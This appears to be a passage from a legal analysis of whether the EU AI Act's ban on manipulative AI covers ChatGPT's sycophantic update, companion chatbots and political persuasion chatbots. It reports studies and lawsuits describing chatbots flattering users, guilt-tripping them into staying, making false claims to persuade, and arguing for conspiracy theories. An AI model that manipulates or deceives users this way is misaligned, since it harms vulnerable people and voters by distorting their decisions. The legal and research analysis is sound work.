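The bans already applied when OpenAI released the update, but the European Commission notes that member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that enforce them. In April, a user in the EU who wanted to rely on point (a) would probably have had to go to a national court, which would first have asked whether ChatGPT's flattery was a manipulative technique.

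OpenAI could have answered that the sycophancy was a fault. The company wanted a more intuitive personality, got an obsequious one, and removed it as soon as it understood the problem. *Designed to Agree*, which concerns an insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI, also treats sycophancy as a product defect. Wanting to please customers isn't suspect in itself. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission lists AI companions designed to be engaging among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they don't manipulate or deceive.

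But a product can be defective because it manipulates people, so calling the flattery a defect doesn't settle whether it was a technique. The argument for calling it a technique is that it was systematic and that training had strengthened it because users liked it. OpenAI described a change in ChatGPT's default personality. If "incidental" means sporadic, as the Commission's source for the word suggests, it is hard to call a default personality incidental.

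Only some of the behaviour seems to qualify. Telling a user that his question is brilliant pleases him but doesn't interfere with his choices. Fuelling anger and urging impulsive action can lead someone to act despite hesitating, which is much closer to undermining free choice. A user could also argue that false reassurance was deceptive, and in the Commission's view deception need not be purposeful. That argument would be more convincing for a claim that hunger strengthens the body than for a compliment, which is mostly opinion.

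### Were OpenAI's precautions appropriate?

The incidental exception also requires appropriate measures. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Guidelines as referring to both preventive and mitigating measures, so OpenAI could rely on what it did after the release as well as before. Before the release, it tested the model in several ways and tried it on a small group. Afterwards, it watched how people used the model over the weekend, started withdrawing it four days after the rollout began, and then published a frank account of its mistakes. OpenAI reacted quickly, and a court should be wary of judging the decision to release the model by what everyone learned afterwards.

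OpenAI's record on prevention is much weaker. The Commission had already warned that RLHF could be gamed, and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. Researchers had been publishing tests for sycophancy since 2022, but OpenAI didn't include any in its release checks. Those tests mostly measured agreement with stated claims, so they might have missed emotional flattery. OpenAI also overrode the only people who had noticed something wrong.

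The trial with real users was a poor safeguard for another reason, which is that it measured largely the same approval that the new training signal rewarded. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly and are more inclined to return to a model that flatters them. A flattering model should therefore do well in such a trial, so the good result gave OpenAI almost no evidence about whether the model was manipulating people.

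On balance, OpenAI's precautions before release were not appropriate to a risk it knew about, although quickly withdrawing the update limited the damage and would be a good reason for a lower fine. A provider that made the same mistake now would have less excuse, because OpenAI's published account describes how such an update can pass ordinary testing.

### Would people have decided otherwise?

Even if a court accepted all this, the user would have to show that the flattery caused him to take a decision that he "would not have otherwise taken". OpenAI could argue that the chatbot only endorsed what the user had already decided, as the well-being company could about the man's training plan. OpenAI's strongest example would be the user who posed as an eating-disorder patient and received the affirmations he or she had asked for.

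The experiments are evidence against part of this argument. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to replies at random, so the two groups should have differed only in the reply they received. Out of every 100 people, about 25 fewer apologised or admitted fault after flattery than after criticism. The experiments can't show which people the flattery affected, but they do show that it affected some. EU consumer law treats a decision not to act as a decision, and a court would probably treat a decision not to apologise the same way. The flattering replies also tended to leave out the other person's side, so people were less informed when they decided.

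The word "otherwise" is hard to apply here because the experiments compare flattery with disapproval, and a chatbot that didn't flatter would not always disapprove. If 65 people in 100 would have apologised after a balanced reply, flattery would have changed the decisions of 15 people, and criticism those of the other ten. If the figure were 50, flattery would have changed nothing. The ban concerns the effect of the technique, so the fair comparison is with the same chatbot without the technique, which none of these experiments included.

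It is also debatable whether the effect is large enough for the ban to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Guidelines require a substantial impact on behaviour, beyond a minor influence. A half-point difference on a seven-point scale, after one conversation about a minor quarrel, may or may not be substantial. Effects might accumulate over months of use, but the update was live for only a few days.

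Some users aren't fooled by sycophancy. In the forum posts that Noshin and colleagues studied, people tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, compared its answers with those of other chatbots and told it to be more critical. Others, including people living with trauma or isolation, knowingly sought affirmation and found it helpful. Such awareness makes it harder to claim that the average user's judgement was impaired, but it doesn't prevent the ban from applying. People who post on such a forum are also probably more alert than most users.

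Material distortion is therefore the hardest condition to establish in this case. The harm condition is almost as hard, because failing to apologise is not significant harm. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that this threshold often excludes psychological harm from chatbot companions. The Commission does count psychological harm, however, and among hundreds of millions of users some were bound to be asking about food, medication or whether to go on living. Serious harm was reasonably likely if flattery changed what those people did, but the existing experiments don't show that it did.

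OpenAI may hold better evidence of distortion than any laboratory study. It released and withdrew the flattering version within about five days, so conversations from those days can be compared with conversations from the weeks before and after, when users had the same product without the flattery. An authority could ask for the conversations of users who mentioned a risky plan in each period and check how many later wrote that they had gone through with it. A rise during those days that disappeared after the rollback would be strong evidence of distortion.

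## Companion chatbots, emotional dependence and suicide cases

OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, but people may talk to a companion chatbot for months or years. Companies market these chatbots as friends, partners or confidants that remember what users disclose, mirror their moods and answer at any hour. Several families blame such conversations for a relative's suicide. A death is significant harm on any definition, so these cases depend on whether the chatbot contributed to it and whether Article 5 bans what the chatbot did.

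### Allegations and findings

The best-known suit concerns Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters, many of them written by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's two co-founders and Google, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the chatbot had urged him to "come home" shortly before he died.

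Federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app company, she declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects in it, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She did not decide whether the app had contributed to the boy's death. The parties settled, and Garcia withdrew the case for good on 15 October 2026. Three other family suits against the company also ended in settlements that month.

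Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company writes that it hopes to find a buyer who will keep the platform running, and that it will wind the platform down if it can't. A buyer that offered the service in the EU under its own name would be its provider and would have to comply with Article 5.

OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports another suit in California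 by a Canadian mother whose daughter died. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states did so on 14 October. By 25 October no court had ruled on the states' claims, and none had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen.

These suits rely on American law, and Garcia's son died before Article 5 applied, but they are useful here because an EU authority may face similar facts. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, recounts an earlier case from 2023, in which a chatbot built on GPT-J, an open-source model, encouraged a Belgian man to kill himself and join it in heaven. Krook's source is a newspaper interview in which the man's widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. She may well be right, but that is her belief and not an official finding.

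The main official finding in Europe concerns data protection. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine for Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check ages properly. It did not find that Replika had manipulated anyone. But the finding on age checks would make it hard for Luka to argue under point (b) that it could not have foreseen children using the app. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model. That kind of information is needed to tell learned behaviour from designed behaviour.

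### Designed, prompted or learned

A company may build manipulation into an app's interface or write it into the model's instructions, or the model may learn it in training. On Character.AI, some of the instructions come from the user who created the character.

The best-measured example of manipulation by companion chatbots occurs when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six of the most downloaded companion apps. The chatbots replied to 37% of them with one of six manipulative tactics, which included making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something the user was about to miss, and writing as though the chatbot were holding the user back. One of the six apps, a wellness product, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

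The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Compared with a neutral goodbye, manipulative farewells increased participants' later activity in the app by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because most people stop writing once they have said goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement better than enjoyment did, and the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app.

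For the distortion condition, these experiments are better evidence than the sycophancy experiments because they compared chats that used the technique with the same kind of chat without it. People who had decided to leave stayed because of what the chatbot wrote. But a few more minutes in an app is not significant harm, and these experiments did not follow anyone for months.

An outside audit cannot establish where the clinging replies came from. An authority with access to the app could send the same goodbyes again with the company's instructions removed. If the clinging stopped, the instructions were responsible. If it continued, the authority could repeat the test on the model as it was before the company's own training. Clinging that appeared only after that training would have been learned from it. If the earlier model already gave clinging replies, they might come from the novels and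 film scripts in its training text, where lovers often plead with each other to stay.

The answer matters because the company can dispute the meaning of "purposefully" only if the model learned the guilt trip.

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic that worked with BEUC on the 2026 report about companions, observed several other behaviours. Its testers invented three vulnerable users and had each chat with one app over six weeks. A lonely man used Replika, a woman in an abusive relationship used a "therapist" character on Character.AI, and a teenage girl used My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. The exercise was small and unscripted, but it gives concrete examples to sort. Because each persona used only one app, differences between the apps may partly reflect differences between the personas.

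| Behaviour | Evidence | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Replika awards points for each message, and more for longer ones | Clinic's tests | Designed |
| Replika offers a paid subscription at moments of intimacy | Clinic's tests | Designed |
| A "therapist" character is evasive about whether it is a professional | Clinic's tests | Prompted by the character's description, perhaps helped by training |
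| Replika, set to "friend", starts a romance and proposes dates | Clinic's tests | Unclear |
| Replika first discourages violent fantasies, then adds suggestions | Clinic's tests | Probably learned |
| Guilt trips at goodbye | De Freitas and colleagues | Unclear |
| A character urges a boy to "come home" | Garcia's allegation | Unclear |

Designed features are the easiest form of manipulation to recognise. AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026) counted 276 dark patterns in five popular companion apps, meaning features that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. The Lab considers it likely that the companies intend to maximise engagement. The count does not prove this intent, but people had to build features such as points and subscription offers, whereas the model can produce a sentence that nobody wrote or foresaw.

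A mixture of instruction and training is also possible, and perhaps common. A company may tell the model to be affectionate and then train it on the conversations that follow. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique notes that Character.AI's privacy policy allows it to train its models on users' information, and that Luka uses small, anonymised portions of messages to improve Replika's performance. Neither policy describes what the training rewards. If either company rewarded replies that keep people talking, replies that make users feel guilty for leaving would score well, as false deadlines did for the retailer's sales chatbot.

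### Two companions in the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission describes one companion app as an example of psychological harm and another as an example of a product outside the ban.

| | Paragraph 88 | Paragraph 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions | Humanlike, and responds to users' emotions |
| Effect on users | Emotional dependence and addiction-like use | More engagement |
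| Likely harm | Potentially suicidal behaviour or harm to other people | No serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency |

The designs are practically the same, so the Commission separates the two apps by what happens to their users. A provider therefore cannot show that its companion is lawful by describing its features. It has to know how its users are doing, and an app of the second kind can become one of the first kind as users grow attached to it or retraining changes its replies.

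In paragraph 134, the Commission says that the lawful companion does not engage in "other" manipulative or deceptive practices, and the example appears under a heading about manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. The Commission therefore seems to regard humanlike emotional design as already a manipulative technique, which it tolerates when it causes no serious harm. On that view, if serious harm became likely, an authority might not need to find another manipulative technique. A company could reply that a friendly voice is an open feature of the product, that customers chose it, and that consent to influence is one of the marks of lawful persuasion.

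It is less clear whether dependence is itself a harm. In paragraph 88 of its guidelines, the Commission treats dependence as a step towards suicidal behaviour. In paragraph 134 it lists "unhealthy attachment and dependency" beside serious psychological and physical harm, as though they were the same kind of thing. In paragraph 116, on children, it lists anxiety and dependence on the service as psychological harms. The guidelines give no firm answer for an adult who neglects his friends for a chatbot but remains in good health.

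SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique objects that the threshold in effect permits manipulation until it causes serious harm. This is accurate, and legislators chose that threshold. The clinic wants the law to cover emotional dependence even when there is no physical injury. The Commission's text does not require physical injury, but its examples for adults tend to end in physical injury, so an authority that brought a case on psychological harm alone would have little to cite.

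The clinic also argues that companions break point (a) because of their design and functions. This claim goes too far, because it conflicts with paragraph 134 and the clinic's own tests found that My AI repeatedly refused romance with the teenage persona and referred her to trusted adults. The clinic follows the legal scholar Claire Boine in reading "purposefully" as referring to a product's intended use, not its developer's state of mind. That reading would suit companions, since their makers advertise a relationship, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot sold as an office assistant that people become attached to anyway.

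### Harm that builds up slowly

Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with a man to stay when he says goodbye, which keeps him online 20 minutes longer each night. He loses little on any one night, but over six months he loses about 60 hours, mostly of sleep, and he may stop calling the friends he used to speak to in the evening.

Besides severity, scale and the other factors already described, the European Commission includes a person's existing state and the cumulative effect of several actions (paragraph 92). Brief, reversible effects may not be significant unless they recur often, as they do in this example. The Commission also says that psychological harm may build up without being apparent at first (paragraph 88).

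In paragraph 91 the Commission limits these factors by requiring that the effects on individuals be material and significant in each case. Harm to one person can therefore add up over time, but trivial harm does not become significant when many people suffer it. If ten million users each lost 20 minutes once, the company would not be in breach. An authority would have to find users whose health, work or relationships had suffered seriously, or show that such damage was reasonably likely.

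Krook doubts that the Act will prevent this kind of harm. The Act does cover cumulative harm, Krook accepts, but a chatbot can worsen someone's mental health over weeks or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. The chatbot reflects the user's low mood, the mood worsens, and the next conversation starts from there. Krook also argues that people trust humanlike chatbots more and so are more exposed to bad advice. Telling them that the chatbot is a machine does not solve the problem, and Krook cites evidence that such labels can even increase trust.

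The Commission's guidelines (paragraphs 74 and 75) take into account techniques that work in combination, and describe a feedback loop in which earlier manipulation makes people less likely to question what they read next. An authority can therefore examine a six-month conversation as a whole.

Krook's worry is harder to answer where no message looks manipulative. A guilt trip is easy to identify in a transcript, but a companion that replies to sadness with sympathy, night after night, may do more damage without writing anything a reader would object to. If the chatbot only offers sympathy, the case fails the second condition. The case is stronger if its sympathetic replies persistently favour staying with it over seeing other people, because an authority can describe and test for that tendency.

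The natural test is an experiment in which a company randomly gives some adult users a version without the suspect behaviour, then compares the two groups' sleep, mood and contact with friends after three months. Companies routinely run such comparisons to measure engagement, so a provider could hardly call the method impractical. The experiment would need ethical safeguards and could not knowingly leave people in danger.

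### Linking a conversation to a death

A family suing for wrongful death has to prove that the chatbot caused that particular death. An authority applying Article 5 needs to show only a plausible link, and it can act before anyone dies.

Even so, a death that follows months of conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot influenced the person. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With so many users, some people in crisis will talk to ChatGPT and later die whether or not it influenced them. The estimate also shows that the risk is foreseeable, which counts against a provider that takes no precautions.

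OpenAI's answer to the Raine family resembles the exception for outside factors in paragraph 96. But the European Commission means events in a person's life that are unknown to the provider and lie "beyond their interactions with the system". Once a user writes that he is thinking of suicide, his state of mind is part of the interaction. If he then dies by suicide, his earlier troubles may still be a cause, perhaps the main one, but the provider can no longer call them unforeseeable.

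Tests by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique suggest that a chatbot can respond when a user discloses self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Replika became distant at the first sign of self-harm and sent helpline numbers when the tester confirmed suicidal thoughts. My AI also offered crisis resources, though it sometimes ended conversations abruptly. The "therapist" on Character.AI sounded sympathetic but did not change its tone as the danger increased, even when the tester mentioned a child in a violent home. A provider whose chatbot did not respond to such disclosures would struggle to argue that its measures were appropriate.

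However, failing to help is not the same as manipulating. The stronger complaint about the "therapist" is that it claimed expertise, avoided stating plainly that it was an AI system and promised that the conversations would stay confidential. If a user believed this and so did not seek real help, the deception changed a decision, and that decision could lead to serious harm. Character.AI would point to the notice beside every conversation that the character is not a real person. The notice would weaken the case, but it may lose much of its effect when the character itself contradicts it.

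The distortion condition is difficult to apply here, as with the man and his training plan, because a person may already have the intention before using the chatbot. Krook describes a British criminal case from 2023 in which a chatbot assured a man who called himself an assassin that he was not mad and would succeed in killing the Queen. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but he had apparently already formed the plan.

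An authority might therefore do better to examine a user's earlier, smaller decisions than the decision to die by suicide. The clinic reports that most of the cases about teenagers who died describe a child who withdrew from family and friends as the chatbot took their place. If a chatbot tells a boy that his parents would not understand him and he stops confiding in them, the authority can examine both the message and a decision he might not otherwise have made. The danger is foreseeable because he no longer confides in the people most likely to notice that he is in trouble. The transcripts in the American suits may contain such messages, but no court has yet made findings about them.

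### Why age counts and loneliness does not

Point (b) looks better suited to a case like Garcia's. It covers anyone under 18 and avoids the disputes over "purposefully" and impaired judgement. The European Commission writes in paragraph 105 that children's immaturity makes them especially likely to form attachments to AI systems. Its example in paragraph 116 is a humanlike system that simulates emotions with children, fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach, since a risk acceptable for adults may not be acceptable for children.

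Learned behaviour still raises three difficulties under point (b). The first is that the Commission, after giving its examples, refers to "deliberate" addictive and exploitative design features. A company could quote that word if nobody had designed its chatbot to cling to users. But the Commission also defines exploitation objectively and states in paragraph 113 that distortion need not be intended, and one adjective in a summary of examples is a weak reason to abandon both statements.

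The vulnerability must also be "due to" age. It should be enough that a lonely 16-year-old's age made him markedly easier to influence, even if a company argues that loneliness would have made an adult susceptible too. The article refers to "any" of the listed vulnerabilities, and the Commission accepts that several may combine.

Paragraph 125, where the Commission explains how to choose between the two bans, creates the most serious difficulty. If the manipulation works regardless of a person's particular vulnerability, point (a) takes precedence, and if it targets a protected group, point (b) applies. Under this approach, a child harmed by a companion that pleads with every user at goodbye would have to rely on point (a), because the companion does not single out children. The company could then again dispute the meaning of "purposefully". A chatbot that had learned to plead more with users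 who mention school would fall under point (b). It would be odd if a company were better off because its chatbot manipulated adults too. The Act contains no such order of precedence, so a court could apply point (b) wherever a chatbot exploited a child's age.

Lonely adults have no such alternative, because the Commission does not count loneliness, which anyone may experience, as a specific social or economic situation. In paragraph 109 it reads "specific" as referring to a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, not to a personal characteristic. Age is covered, even though everyone has been a child, because the article names it expressly. A date of birth is also much easier to establish than loneliness.

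SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique objects that lonely people are the customers companion apps seek. It distinguishes members of structurally vulnerable groups from people who are temporarily vulnerable, and finds that the ban largely overlooks the latter. The practical argument for the Commission's reading, that a company cannot tell who is lonely, is also weak for companion apps. Users tell a companion that they are lonely, often in the first conversation, and the app may store this for later use.

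Some lonely adults will qualify under point (b) on another ground. Long-term depression may amount to a disability, an older person may be susceptible because of cognitive decline, and an isolated migrant may be in a specific social situation. Everyone else depends on point (a). Suppose two equally lonely users of the same app, aged 17 and 19, receive the same pleas not to leave, which the model learned in training. If both come to serious harm, the 17-year-old may be able to rely on point (b), while the 19-year-old would have to persuade a court that a technique nobody intended was purposeful.

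Providers therefore need to know their users' ages, but the clinic found the age checks easy to evade. Character.AI and My AI refused an account to a tester who entered too low an age, then accepted the same email address with a higher one, although on Character.AI the tester first had to take an extra step or clear the browser data. Replika blocked the address. When testers hinted during a chat that they were younger than they had declared, Character.AI and My AI continued the chat, while Replika asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

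## Political persuasion by chatbots

Companion chatbots influence people through attachment, often over months. A chatbot that argues about politics can change someone's opinion in ten minutes, and the user can read every argument it makes. The European Commission excludes "lawful persuasion" from the Article 5 bans, so an authority would have to decide whether such a chatbot persuades or manipulates people.

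### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. For each conversation, the researchers told the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

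The models moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. Talking to a model moved people 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message from it. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36–42% of the shift.

| Change | Effect on the opinion shift | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | +1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
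| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 points | Share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |

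Tailoring the arguments to a participant's views or personal details added only about 0.4 points, although the Commission gives personalised messages as an example of a manipulative technique. The most persuasive changes led the models to make more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. It made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

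The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The models moved opinions by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

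Shifts in support for candidates look smaller. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, about a third of the shift remained weeks later, and the chatbots were less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. The Spokesman-Review reports that the chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims.

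### Trained, instructed or a by-product

A company can train a model to persuade, or a customer can instruct an ordinary model to do so. Persuasiveness can also be a by-product of training a model to be helpful. The ban's word "purposefully" is hardest to apply in this last case, because nobody wanted the model to persuade anyone.

Deliberate training can make even small models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. With its help, an open model with eight billion weights moved opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, at least as much as the older GPT-4o. Training on examples of successful conversations did not help. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested texts by a similar model on 835 Americans. They found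 that training on examples of persuasive arguments helped, but further training on preferences between arguments did not. The results may differ partly because these participants read texts instead of conversing with the model.

A provider that rewards a model for changing minds may not want it to deceive anyone, but the training can still produce deception, as it did with the simulated prosecutors that invented evidence. Wei and colleagues found that those models also became more coercive, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The provider would struggle to call the result incidental, as would the retailer whose sales chatbot invented deadlines.

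A customer may ask a model only to persuade, and the model may add the manipulation itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people after giving it hidden aims, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told some versions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency, and gave others only the aim and an instruction not to deceive anyone. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies from the first group contained a manipulative cue, and so did 8.8% of replies from the second. A customer who wrote the second kind of instruction could truthfully say they had not asked for manipulation.

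The same tests suggest that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to measure influence. In many cases, instructing the model to manipulate made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other people or groups was correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, but an authority that found many manipulative cues in a chatbot's transcripts would need separate evidence that they had distorted anyone's decisions.

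The best evidence that persuasiveness can be a by-product of training comes from the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) treat the two as equal in scale and attribute the later version's 3.5-point lead in persuasiveness to OpenAI's further training. Outsiders cannot see what that training rewarded, so it is only an inference that nobody was aiming at persuasion. Both versions were also instructed to persuade. The comparison therefore shows that ordinary development can make a model much better at persuading when asked, but not that it will persuade people unasked.

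Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether a model can shift readers' opinions without being told to. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the student protests of 1968, either written by GPT-4o or taken from Wikipedia. The GPT-4o summaries were accurate and the model had not been told to take a side, but people who read them gave slightly more liberal answers afterwards than those who read Wikipedia's (3.57 against 3.47 on a five-point scale). The experiment covered only two events, and it compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, so it cannot show which of the two was closer to neutral. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) calls the effects modest but adds that they could compound with frequent use.

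Training a model to persuade on harmless topics can also make it try to persuade on harmful ones. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 1,000 factual arguments about uncontroversial subjects, then tested it with simulated users and no instruction to persuade. The trained model tried to talk users into conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23% before training. It also argued for plainly harmful acts in 4% of cases, which it had never done before. The study did not measure whether these attempts succeeded. A shop that trained its assistant to recommend products could therefore end up with one that argues about politics, although nobody has yet shown that such an assistant would change many minds.

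### Is it lawful persuasion?

In paragraphs 127 to 131 of its guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by how the influence works. A persuasive system is open about its objectives and how it functions. It gives people relevant and accurate information and lets them weigh it and choose freely. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses in ways that benefit the manipulator and harm the person.

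Consent can make an otherwise suspect technique acceptable. The Commission would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if the learner knew about them and freely agreed. It also considers a practice more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with other laws, such as data protection law. It does not explain what happens if a system meets only some of these criteria.

Suppose a voter asks a general-purpose chatbot about a referendum on a new nuclear power station. The chatbot makes 20 claims in favour, six of them false. It learned in training to give confident, detailed answers because people like them. Nobody trained or instructed it to favour nuclear power, and it uses no hidden technique.

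A voter who asks a chatbot for information can read everything it writes, but may not realise that he is getting one side of an argument. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that framed a budget question around particular values changed people's choices without saying that they were trying to persuade them. The researchers worry that users may mistake the model's arguments for a clearer version of their own views. Users who make that mistake have not consented to being persuaded.

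If the company or a client had told the chatbot to support the power station, that aim could be disclosed. When the slant is a by-product, there is no aim to disclose, and the provider can only warn users that answers may be one-sided. Such a warning can make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a model that argued against misconceptions participants held. Of those who saw no warning, 34.4% reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who had read a strong warning about the model's political bias. But the model was correcting misconceptions, so a provider that put this warning on every answer would also weaken the chatbot's good advice.

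The false claims are the provider's biggest problem because the Commission could treat them as a deceptive technique. It does not think deception has to be intentional, and its exception for hallucinations does not cover systems deployed in sensitive contexts such as elections.

It is harder to decide whether the chatbot respects the voter's judgement. In the 2026 experiments, the models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When more of a persuader's claims were false, participants were hardly any more likely to suspect it of making things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling they had learned a lot as true ones were. Arguably, nobody can weigh 20 claims delivered at that speed, but campaign leaflets also contain many arguments, and people can't reliably spot the false ones there either. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) expected the effect to fade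 faster than that of human persuaders if the flood of text had stopped people from thinking critically, but it didn't fade faster. The volume of claims is therefore weak evidence of manipulation when the claims are true.

This chatbot doesn't meet the Commission's description of lawful persuasion because of the false claims, but the ban applies only if there is also distortion and significant harm.

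### Is a change of opinion a distortion?

The Act takes its concept of material distortion almost word for word from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. But the directive refers to "economic" behaviour and "transactional" decisions, and the legislators left both adjectives out of Article 5.

| | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Consumers | Anyone |
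| Decision affected | About a transaction | Any |
| Benchmark | Average consumer, or average member of a targeted group | Average individual in the group affected, or one person if the influence is personalised |
| Harm | None required | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely |

The opinion shifts in the experiments don't directly measure impairment. A voter can judge well and move 30 points after hearing a good argument, or be misinformed by an invented accident statistic and move only two. The Commission requires a substantially reduced ability to decide, so an authority would have to show what the voter failed to understand as well as how far his opinion moved.

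An average shift also doesn't show how many decisions changed. A ten-point shift could move every voter from 45 to 55, across the middle of the scale, or from 10 to 20, which would probably change nobody's vote. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) more usefully report that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. But accurate arguments produced some of those changes.

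As with flattery, the fair comparison is with the same chatbot without its false claims. If each claim adds 0.3 points, removing six lowers the shift by 1.8 points. If the chatbot replaced them with true claims, the shift might not fall at all. The 0.3 figure is rough, because it comes from comparing styles of argument and not from adding single claims, but on that estimate the falsehoods would seldom have changed the outcome. An authority could answer that some claims matter more than others. A false claim that the reactor cannot leak radiation could decide the vote of someone who worries about safety, and the Commission counts knowledge of the risks as part of an informed decision.

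Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that the directive's benchmark is the "average consumer", who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The benchmark is not statistical, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of customers were misled. But the Court remarked in *Compass Banca* (2024) that a practice escapes the ban if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer", as Luzak (2025) notes in *European "consumer" notion*.

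In that case, an Italian lender offered customers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy. The Italian competition authority objected that this presentation, which the Court called framing, could make people think they had to buy the policy to get the loan. The Court held that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions, but not every risk of bias amounts to material distortion. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the judgment a cautious update of the average-consumer benchmark. An authority still has to establish that the practice distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation.

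If the Court applied the same approach to Article 5, the experiments would help an injured user answer a provider who claimed that chatbots persuade only the naive, since the participants were thousands of ordinary adults. The experiments would help much less where a chatbot's answer is accurate but slanted. The GPT-4o history summaries resemble the lender's offer, since they influenced readers through how they presented true facts. The Commission accepts that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, but a difference of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale is not enough to establish that the summaries did so.

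### Votes, beliefs and harm to democracy

A vote is a decision, and nothing in the wording excludes it, because the Act dropped the word "transactional". The directive does not cover votes, because it concerns practices that directly influence consumers' decisions about products.

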